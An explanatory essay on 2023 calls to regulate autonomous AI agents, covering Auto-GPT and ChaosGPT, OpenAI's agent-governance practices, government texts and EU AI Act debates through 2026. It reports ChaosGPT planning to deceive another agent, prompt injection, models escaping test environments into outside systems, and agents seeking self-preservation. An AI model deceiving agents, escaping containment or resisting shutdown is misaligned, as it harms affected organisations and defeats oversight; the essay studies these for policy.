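# Calls to regulate and supervise autonomous AI agents in 2023: the proposals and their limits

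## What AI agents were in 2023 and what prompted the calls

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps to pursue a goal, with limited direct supervision. A chatbot only returns answers, so a person has to act on them. Until the spring of 2023, most people who had used a language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) had used it as a chatbot, usually OpenAI's ChatGPT. Then, in just over two weeks, a company and a few hobbyists released software that let GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, search the web, write files and run code to pursue a goal the user had typed in once.

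These first agents worked badly, but they changed the argument about AI regulation because they raised a question that chatbots mostly had not, which was how people can supervise a system that keeps acting while nobody is watching. Over the rest of 2023, researchers, companies, security bodies and legislators proposed outright bans, tests before release, human approval of actions, limits on permissions, monitoring, shutdown, identification and liability. Many of these proposals were aimed at chatbots or powerful models, and some suited agents better than others.

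### From chatbot to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the March 2023 announcement of a feature that connected ChatGPT to outside services, noted that this text can contain useful instructions, but that following them takes "another process". With a chatbot, a person follows the instructions. A user might ask for a marketing plan, read it, discard half of it, ask again and eventually send some emails. Each step gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong, a safeguard that nobody had to design.

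An agent program is ordinary software that takes over the user's part by calling the model repeatedly, storing its notes and carrying out the actions it chooses. Fast Company's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* explained in April 2023 that programmers built the first ones from loops and functions, the most familiar programming tools. One early example ran to 105 lines of code. These programs used the same model that answered chatbot questions. Turning a chatbot into an agent therefore required no new model, training run or large computer, which is a problem for any rule that applies only when a developer trains or releases a model.

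Auto-GPT, the best known of these programs, shows the mechanism. Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, follows it through a small job, a recipe for vegan chocolate. Before the loop starts, the program asks GPT-4 to turn the request into a named role, here "RecipeGPT", with five sub-goals. These go into a standing instruction along with some constraints, a list of permitted commands and the format that every answer must take. Then the cycle begins:

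1. The program sends GPT-4 the standing instruction, a summary of what has happened so far and a request to pick the next command. On the first pass the summary is just "I was created".
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one proposed command, in a structured format that software can read. For RecipeGPT the first command is a web search for popular recipes.
3. The program extracts the command, runs the search and saves the text it finds to a file.
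4. The program converts what went in and what came out into embeddings, lists of numbers that make it possible to look up passages by their meaning, and stores them in a database.
5. The program draws on that database to have GPT-4 summarise everything so far, and the summary goes into the next prompt.

The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the user interrupts it.

Text becomes action only in step 3. The model never accesses the web itself, so anyone who wants to approve, block or record an agent's individual actions has to do it at that step, in the agent program. In step 5, the model picks the next command using only a summary of its earlier work. This weakness turned out to matter in practice, because the agent may well repeat work that the summary leaves out.

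Several parties can also share responsibility for an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the developer, which trains the model, from the deployer, which builds and runs the agent on top of it, and the user, who gives the agent its goal. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the developer because it trained GPT-4. A second company is a deployer because it writes the app, which includes designing the interface, choosing the standing instruction and supplying an email template for invitations. OpenAI is also a deployer because it serves the model and connects it to tools such as a place to run code. The customer who enters her scheduling requirements in the app is the user.

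Auto-GPT fitted this scheme poorly. Its author gave the program away, and users ran it on their own machines with their own paid access to GPT-4. Each user was therefore also, for most practical purposes, partly the deployer. No business stood between the model's developer and the public, so a regulator who wanted to put duties on the deployer would have struggled to find one.

### March and April 2023

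OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023 (Willison 2023, *ChatGPT plugins*, blog post). The first partners included Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Zapier, which links thousands of other apps. OpenAI also supplied two restricted plugins of its own, a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, and a code interpreter that had no internet access.

The next day the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out how odd it was that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety, yet had partnered with Zapier to let ChatGPT execute over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. Someone replied that the model "is not an agent and has no goals", and that giving it controls was dangerous only in the way a self-driving car is. That was a defensible description of GPT-4, but within a week hobbyists had given the model goals and were running it in a loop to pursue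 them.

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether he could automate the whole process. According to VentureBeat, his tweet of 26 March about a prototype drew more than a million views, and he released the program, BabyAGI, a few days later. He modelled it on his own working day, in which he took the first task on his list, added new ones as they came up, then reordered the list. Kahn (2023) noted in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses. Other developers soon wrote versions that executed them.

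Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh whose company applies video-game techniques to other fields, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March. He originally wanted a tool to email him the day's AI news, but the program he published could search the internet, write and debug code, and start further agents to handle subtasks.

Within a week, on 5 April, a user posted a video of "ChaosGPT", which was Auto-GPT with five goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user had switched on "continuous mode", which lets the program run without stopping for approval, despite a warning quoted in The Quint's *There's an AI Bot Named ChaosGPT* that it might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, picked out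 the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and started a second agent on the older GPT-3.5 model to do more research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming, but this failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. It posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers and had no other effect on the world.

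Interest in AI agents grew faster in April 2023 than legislatures could respond. AgentGPT, which let people who could not code try an agent in a web browser, launched on 8 April and had over 280,000 users nine days later. By then Auto-GPT had 82,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, more than PyTorch, a software library used in much AI research. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a better measure of interest than of use.

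### How well they worked

AI agents did not work well in 2023. When the developer Sully Omar asked one for market research on waterproof shoes, it drifted into researching shoelaces. "They get confused," he told Fast Company, explaining that an agent could not tell when it had already done something and was stuck in a loop. Loops also cost money, because users paid for each call to GPT-4. Oren Etzioni, founding CEO of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that a runaway bill was the most immediate risk.

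Daniel Jeffries, a former chief information officer of the AI company Stability AI, told VentureBeat that Auto-GPT "fails 15-30% of the time in reasoning". This is one practitioner's figure, and it is unclear whether he meant single steps or whole tasks. If he meant steps, and one bad step spoils the job, a ten-step task would succeed about 20% of the time at the lower failure rate and about 3% of the time at the higher. The same error rate in a chatbot is only irritating, because the user sees each answer before acting on it.

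Proper measurements in the autumn supported the earlier evidence. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps of looking things up, such as finding the enrolment of a particular acne trial on a US government website. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly with plugins that the researchers had picked by hand for each question. The researchers called Auto-GPT's results disappointing and also found it slow. One of them worked at AutoGPT, so hostility is unlikely to explain the criticism. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper on a later agent, lists Auto-GPT's scores as 15% on the easiest questions (up to about five steps), under 1% on the next level (roughly five to ten steps), and zero on the hardest. That steep fall is about what compounding errors would produce. GAIA's questions involved nothing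 riskier than clicking through websites, and none required an agent to post, book or upload anything.

The sceptics had a good case. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, called Auto-GPT "a fun experiment" and "nothing more", and said that most of the impressive demonstrations were heavily cherry-picked. The project's own page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, also described it as an experimental application.

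People who were alarmed mostly accepted all this. They worried about how little work it had taken to turn a chatbot into an agent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in deep learning, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) cites Auto-GPT as proof that it is "fairly easy" to turn a question-answering system into one that acts on the internet with no human in the loop, which "greatly increases the potential for harm". Much of people's confidence in chatbots had depended on a person deciding whether to act on the answers, and free software could now remove that person. The same software would also work with later models.

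The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a related argument about ChaosGPT in its newsletter. It said the bot lacked both the intelligence and the means to do harm, but illustrated the "unilateralist's curse": once a system capable of severe harm exists, it takes only one person to ask for that harm. Someone had asked, as a joke, within a week of Auto-GPT's release. Both arguments depend on models getting much better, which was still a forecast in 2023.

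### Who asked for what

Safety researchers mainly addressed governments, and mainly about systems that did not exist yet. Bengio asked the senators for faster national and international regulation, much more safety research, and publicly funded defences against rogue AI. He also wanted a ban on powerful systems that nobody could convincingly show to be safe. Others wanted evidence first. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues from the testing nonprofit METR gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Even so, the researchers thought their tests could not rule out far more capable agents in the next generation of models, unless developers also tested those models partway through training.

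Companies asked for shared norms and promised restraint. Shavit and colleagues wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on baseline practices. They offered seven as a start and said they had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. The start-ups' promises were more informal. AgentGPT was doubling daily at the time, and its three founders were sleeping a couple of hours a night. One of them, Adam Watkins, told VentureBeat that they would log what agents did and let users confirm actions before they happened. Matt Shumer, whose company HyperWrite had just released an agent that could browse the web, said they were taking their time "to do this the right way".

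Security bodies treated agents as a software problem and addressed developers. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on language models in the summer of 2023. They wanted developers to assume that a model could be tricked and to limit the damage when it was. A central concern was prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent mistakes it for instructions. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could be used for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent emails.

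### What agents can do in late 2026

The forecast came true. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then measures an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2023 the best models handled tasks of a few minutes, such as fixing a simple bug, according to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, several hundred times longer than in 2023, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On GAIA, where Auto-GPT had averaged 5%, *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports that agents score 73 to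 76%, though on a different set of the questions.

Estimates of long time horizons are rough. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Everyday work also looks harder than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models' judgment lags as well. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

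## Which 2023 proposals covered agents and which covered only chatbots or models

A rule covers AI agents only if its wording identifies them. Lawmakers in 2023 had several familiar ways to define what they wanted to regulate: by the content a system produces, the computing power used to make a model, or the purpose a system serves. None of these separates an agent from a chatbot, because both can run on the same model, serve the same purpose and produce the same words. The main government texts of 2023 do not define an AI agent. Two groups of researchers offered definitions that year, and both treated being an agent as a matter of degree.

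### Two definitions of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Their paper appeared in February, more than a month before Auto-GPT. The characteristics are:

- underspecification, or how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone telling it how;
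- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all of these steps itself. This saves the researcher a lot of work, but somebody else's software now determines which papers count as relevant.

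The idea comes partly from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent who has different information and incentives, without spelling out every step. Chan and colleagues treated humans as the principal and software as the agent. They also separated agency from autonomy, which they took to be closest to directness of impact. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so they called it autonomous without agency. This distinction is useful when reading legislation, which tends to use "autonomy" for both.

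Chan and colleagues used the word "agent" to counter the mistaken belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They agreed that people remain responsible, even though the word may seem to excuse developers, and pointed out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

OpenAI's white paper followed in December. In it, Shavit and colleagues defined agenticness as the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with "limited direct supervision", and split it into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject. Environmental complexity covers how many fields, people and tools are involved and how long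 the work takes. A system that is expert at every board game has more of it than one that is expert only at chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with surprises, and human customer-service staff have more of it than automated systems that follow fixed rules. Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention, as a car does when it can drive itself in certain conditions.

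The two lists overlap, but the Auto-GPT of 2023 would rank quite differently on them. Most of Chan and colleagues' characteristics depend on a system's design or its connections to the world. Auto-GPT in continuous mode, which runs without approval, scores high on these even while it is stuck in a loop. OpenAI's components mostly measure success, and Auto-GPT rarely succeeded, so it scores low on them. A regulator would need to consider both lists, because an incompetent agent with a credit card can do harm through its mistakes. In an example from OpenAI's white paper, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A rule based only on OpenAI's components could treat that assistant as less of a concern than one that buys the right ingredients.

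### Why a scale is hard to write into law

Both groups had good reasons not to draw a line between agents and other systems. Chan and colleagues noted that philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and AI researchers all mean different things by agency, and that a yes-or-no definition would invite confusion. Shavit and colleagues saw "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4, and expected progress along each of their four dimensions. The events of spring 2023 fit this view. GPT-4 gained plugins, then a loop that called it repeatedly, then a setting that let it act without the user's approval. Each change made it somewhat more agentic, and choosing one as the point where it became an agent would be arbitrary.

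A legal duty, however, either applies or does not. Laws often turn a scale into a duty by setting a threshold, as they do for drink-driving, but the drink-driving threshold relies on a unit and an instrument that everyone accepts. Agenticness had no unit in 2023. There was no agreed test for environmental complexity, and nobody could say how much adaptability makes up for a lack of independence. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, has since become the nearest thing to a unit. But it measures competence, not whether the agent can only read a calendar or can also empty a bank account.

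Classification is also difficult because agenticness depends on a system's setup, which people can change in seconds. A user who switched Auto-GPT to continuous mode greatly increased the directness of its impact without changing the model or the code. A regulator trying to classify Auto-GPT on the day of its release would have had to decide which configuration to classify.

Legislators who need a threshold therefore tend to choose something they can count, often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer knows this number before release, and it is hard to dispute. But it stays the same when someone runs the model in a loop to make it act as an agent.

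The other option is to give officials a list of factors to weigh. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, uses both methods for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place individual models in that category. The criteria, according to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". This is the closest that any binding text negotiated in 2023 came to a scale of agenticness. A list of factors lets officials respond to new kinds of model, but developers cannot easily work out in advance whether the extra duties will apply to them.

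### OpenAI's white paper as a proposal

The white paper has sixteen authors, led by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage. It could use a scale of agenticness more easily than a law could, because its suggestions bind nobody, including OpenAI. A deployer can add precautions gradually as its system becomes more agentic, and no official has to decide when the first one becomes compulsory.

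The cheesecake example also shows the purpose of the proposed shared practices. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer, so each can blame the others. If everyone had agreed in advance on what a careful developer, deployer and user should do, it would be easier to see who had fallen short, and courts, regulators and insurers would have a standard to apply.

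The seven practices are:

1. evaluating suitability for the task;
2. constraining the action-space and requiring approval;
3. setting agents' default behaviours;
4. legibility of agent activity;
5. automatic monitoring;
6. attributability;
7. interruptibility and maintaining control.

Shavit and colleagues followed each of the seven practices with open questions that they thought people must address before anyone codifies it. They called the whole set "insufficient for fully mitigating the risks from present day AI systems", let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. They also acknowledged that none of the seven covers how to stop an attacker from hijacking an agent, although they expected this to be a significant challenge. The omission is odd because their company's own testers had already used plugins for prompt injection.

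### What the government texts covered

The table lists the white paper alongside six of the main government texts of 2023. The Hawley-Blumenthal framework is an outline for legislation by US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The G7 code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks on AI among seven large democracies and the EU. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted.

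| Text | Date | Binding force | What triggers it | Does it regulate actions? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | Binding | Offering the public in mainland China a service that generates content | No | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework | September 2023 | None | Developing a sophisticated general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk uses | Only some high-risk decisions | Congress never enacted it |
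| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Binding on federal agencies, with reporting duties for some companies | For the reporting duties, mainly training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Only as a subject of developers' test reports | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Voluntary | Developing an "advanced AI system" | Only as a risk for developers to assess | Still voluntary |
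| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Political statement | Nothing; it creates no duties | No | Still a political statement |
| EU AI Act | Political agreement in December 2023 | Binding | A system's intended use; for models, their capabilities | In part, through high-risk uses and a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
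| OpenAI white paper | December 2023 | None | A high degree of agenticness | Yes | Still a set of suggestions |

China's measures are the clearest example of a rule for chatbots. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public, and they make the provider responsible for that content, much as a publisher would be. They don't address autonomy or tool use. A provider must act if it discovers a customer using the service for something illegal, but this duty concerns the customer's conduct and would apply equally to a chatbot. An agent that serves the public in China is covered because it generates content, regardless of what else it does.

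The Hawley-Blumenthal framework would have required licences for developers of models such as GPT-4. It comes closest to regulating actions when it calls for "safety brakes" on AI in "high-risk or consequential situations", including notice when AI makes decisions and a right to human review. The senators evidently had in mind people affected by someone else's use of AI, such as an applicant whom a bank turns down. People who use an agent themselves have a different need, to find out what it has decided on their behalf.

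Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed, has some of the best wording on agents in any government text of the year. It required developers of the largest models to report the results of any tests they had run on "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Its definition of a dangerous model also mentions evading "human control or oversight". But the order only required developers to report tests, and it applied only to those training models with more compute than a threshold set above outside analysts' estimates for GPT-4, so people who built agents on top of existing models had nothing to report.

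Under the G7 code, developers should look for risks from "system interaction and tool use", such as "the capacity to control physical systems", and from models that copy themselves. The Bletchley Declaration is vaguer. It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but doesn't mention tools. The preamble to the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, repeats the G7 and Bletchley wording almost exactly in its list of risks that "international approaches" had identified. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create legal duties.

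The EU AI Act's operative text is broader. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". *Recital 12* explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This definition clearly covers agents, but it also covers chatbots and spam filters. A company's obligations depend on other parts of the Act, chiefly on whether its system is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement.

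When these texts mention tools or autonomy, they mostly treat them as properties of a powerful model that its developer should examine. That was sensible, given how quickly hobbyists had turned GPT-4 into an agent. But this approach gives few responsibilities to the deployer and the user, who choose the agent's tools and permissions.

### One refund and two assistants

Suppose a customer pays €90 for headphones that break within a week, and she asks an AI assistant to help her get her money back. One assistant drafts an email, which she reads, edits and sends. Another, running on the same model, sends the email itself and accepts a €40 settlement offer. She learns about this when the money arrives, by which time she is €50 short and may have lost the right to claim the rest.

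China's measures apply equally to the two assistants, since both generate text for a member of the public. Executive Order 14110 would not have distinguished between them either, because its main trigger was the compute used to train the model, which both assistants share. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal, the model's developer would have held the licence in both cases, and a dispute over headphones probably would not have counted as a "consequential situation". The Bletchley Declaration imposes no obligations. A developer that followed the G7 code would have examined the risks of tool use before release, which might have made the second assistant somewhat more careful, but the code has no provision for the company that builds a refund assistant.

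The EU AI Act treats the two assistants differently because of its disclosure rule. An assistant meant only for refunds escapes the Act's strictest requirements whether it drafts or sends, because refunds for consumer goods are not among the eight high-risk areas. But Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The customer interacts with both assistants and presumably knows what they are. The shop's employee deals only with the second, and so would probably be entitled to a notice.

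If the shop answers its emails with a bot, even this difference disappears. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, guidance from an industry foundation, explains that the notice rule doesn't cover an agent that talks only to another machine. Two agents could then settle the claim for €40 with no notice to anyone, because the rule depends on whether an agent talks to a person, not on what it agrees to.

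The customer has no duties under the Act, even though she sets the goal and grants access to the email account. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but excludes "personal non-professional activity". This exclusion is reasonable, since few people would want to do compliance work before asking an assistant to return headphones, but it leaves the duties entirely to the company that supplied the assistant.

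*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common business agents by what they do and which EU laws apply. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and processes refunds triggers the AI Act's transparency rules, data protection law and, if it works on an online platform, the Digital Services Act. It becomes high-risk only if a company builds it into decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk from the start. The two agents use roughly the same technology, but the Act treats them differently because of whose rights are at stake.

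Only the white paper treats sending and accepting as important in themselves. Several of its practices, such as approval and interruptibility, matter little until an assistant can take actions. No company had to follow these practices.

Contract law, consumer law and data protection law all existed before 2023, and some of them may help the customer. But they would mostly help her after the assistant had accepted, and none of the AI rules in the table would have required it to ask her first.

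### The dispute over the EU AI Act

People often reply that a law can govern agents without mentioning them. The EU AI Act is the best test of this claim because it is the broadest binding text of the group, and officials, legislators and lawyers have spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about this question.

In 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, cited the rapid release of agents by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked the Commission whether there would be a dedicated strategy (Bertuzzi, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied with "preliminary observations". Lagodinsky was not satisfied and warned that the AI Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, 2025).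 In April 2026, Virkkunen said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, along with its transparency rules for generative AI (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026).

The European Commission sets out its position most fully in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official guidance. The Commission considers an agent an AI system because it typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface. The existing definitions are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and every rule for AI systems and models applies to agents. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require safeguards in an agent's design. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. If it does, the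 model's developer must assess and reduce those risks, including those from using the model in agents.

There is a good case for writing a law this way. Nannini and colleagues argue that the legislators deliberately defined systems by what they do, so that they would not have to update the definition for every new design. They also find that an agent meets every element of the definition. A definition of "agent" written in 2023 would probably have described something like Auto-GPT's loop, and companies with newer designs would now be arguing that it did not apply to them.

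The Act's rules for models also address agents more fully than its rules for systems do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticizes the Act but credits it on this point. The Commission's AI Office arranged a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The code calls for developers to test models in combination with tools and agent programs, which should reveal problems that a series of single questions to a chatbot would miss. It also lists loss of control as one of four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess.

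In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission addressed another weakness. A system's high-risk status can depend on its intended use, so a company could try to avoid the rules by describing its agent as a general assistant and forbidding high-risk uses in the small print. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes such uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the company's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A general assistant that handles refunds could therefore be high-risk because it can also screen job applicants, but an assistant built only for refunds still would not be.

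Lagodinsky's objection to the definition looks like the weakest of the criticisms. The Act's list of outputs ("predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions") omits actions, but the words "such as" before it make it open-ended. An agent that accepts €40 has also made a decision by any ordinary meaning of the word. The Commission's guidance is worded a little less firmly than its conclusion, with "typically" and "usually" in the key sentence. The Commission explains that people use "agent" for too many different things for it to be more precise.

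*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticizes the Act for relying on an intended purpose that the provider fixes in advance. It argues that an agent works out its own steps, so its intermediate actions are "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". This seems overstated, because a developer who cannot predict each step can still foresee that an agent with permission to change a live database might delete something. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse already includes interaction "with other systems, including other AI systems".

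The same paper makes a better point about roles, with the example of a company that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The model's developer has never seen this arrangement, and the company may not understand the model. The Act partly addresses this, since a business that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, with a provider's duties. The lack of information is harder to solve. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on someone else's tools and settings. This year's amendments to the Act help when a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

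Other critics accept that the Act applies to agents but question whether its requirements suit them. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but there is no single correct allocation to compare the agent's with. The Act's list of attacks that providers must guard against includes data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, but omits prompt injection. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent is of limited use once it has placed an order that nobody can reverse.

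These problems are serious, but several are matters of detail that technical standards could fix. Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves ask for standards and official guidance that deal explicitly with agents, not for a new law. Unlike most critics, Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements at all. If they are right, the Act already forbids some agents, at least on paper, and companies should worry that it is too strict.

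Models can also cause problems during testing, before they are released. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reported in September a series of incidents in which models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI escaped test environments and reached other organisations' systems. A Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist, but wants the AI Office to have more staff, expertise and political support.

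Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less sure. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that its duties depend on concepts such as placing something on the market. An agent that escapes from a test may harm a real company before its developer has offered it to anyone. The wording on a model's whole life supports the Commission's view, but the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a product support Gori's, since they are hard to apply when there is no product yet. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission therefore evidently believes that at least some duties apply before release.

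### What applies now

The Commission's claim that the rules are in place is truer for models than for the agents built on them. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of its remaining rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with new enforcement powers, according to a press release from the European Commission (2026). Providers of agents that deal with people must now tell those people they are dealing with an AI. The AI Office can require the developer of a dangerous model to restrict or withdraw it, and has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers.

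The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit assessment, were due to start on the same day. An amending law, which the National Law Review describes as the first substantive change to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, and that companies that follow them will be presumed to comply. That is a fair reason to wait, particularly if the standards deal with agents properly. In the meantime, a company can release an agent that screens job applicants without having to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

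Adding new kinds of agent to the high-risk list will also take time. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that many member states saw no need to change the list, mostly because the rules did not yet apply and there was little experience to learn from. The Commission can add uses to the list by itself, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. An agent that settles a customer's €40 claim is outside all eight areas, which the Commission does not have to review until August 2028.

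## Bans and licences for autonomous systems

The strictest proposals of 2023 would have barred companies from building or selling powerful agents until someone had shown that the agents were safe. Bengio published the best-known version on his blog on 7 May, about five weeks after Auto-GPT appeared. Later that year, he and others also proposed licences, compulsory withdrawal from the market and limits on what AI systems may do. Governments have adopted very few of these proposals, but the arguments for them matter more now that agents work.

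### Scientists and executives

In a post he has since revised, Bengio divided AI systems into "scientists", which form theories and answer questions, and "executives", which act. He thought scientists could be enormously useful on their own. They could help people understand how diseases work or find materials that capture carbon dioxide, while people chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Nobody would then need to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In the original wording, which a critic copied into *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, Bengio said his argument pointed towards a ban on "powerful autonomous AI systems that can act in the world" unless someone proves them safe.

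Bengio argued against executive AI systems because a system with a goal has to work out intermediate steps, or subgoals, and its developers can't foresee them all. He imagined asking a system to cure cancer. It might disrupt the molecular pathway that cancer cells use to evade the immune system, when nobody had noticed that human reproduction depends on the same pathway. He also expected systems to adopt the subgoal of staying switched on, since this helps with almost any other goal.

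A scientist would avoid the problem because its training involves no goals in the world. Bengio wanted to base it on Bayesian inference, a way of reasoning with many theories at once. The system gives each theory a probability, which is higher if the theory is simple and explains the data well. It then works out what each theory implies about a question and averages the results:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

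The sum runs over every possible theory, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Bengio planned to train large neural networks to approximate it. They would learn to estimate probabilities accurately, and the training would not reward them for pleasing anyone or achieving anything.

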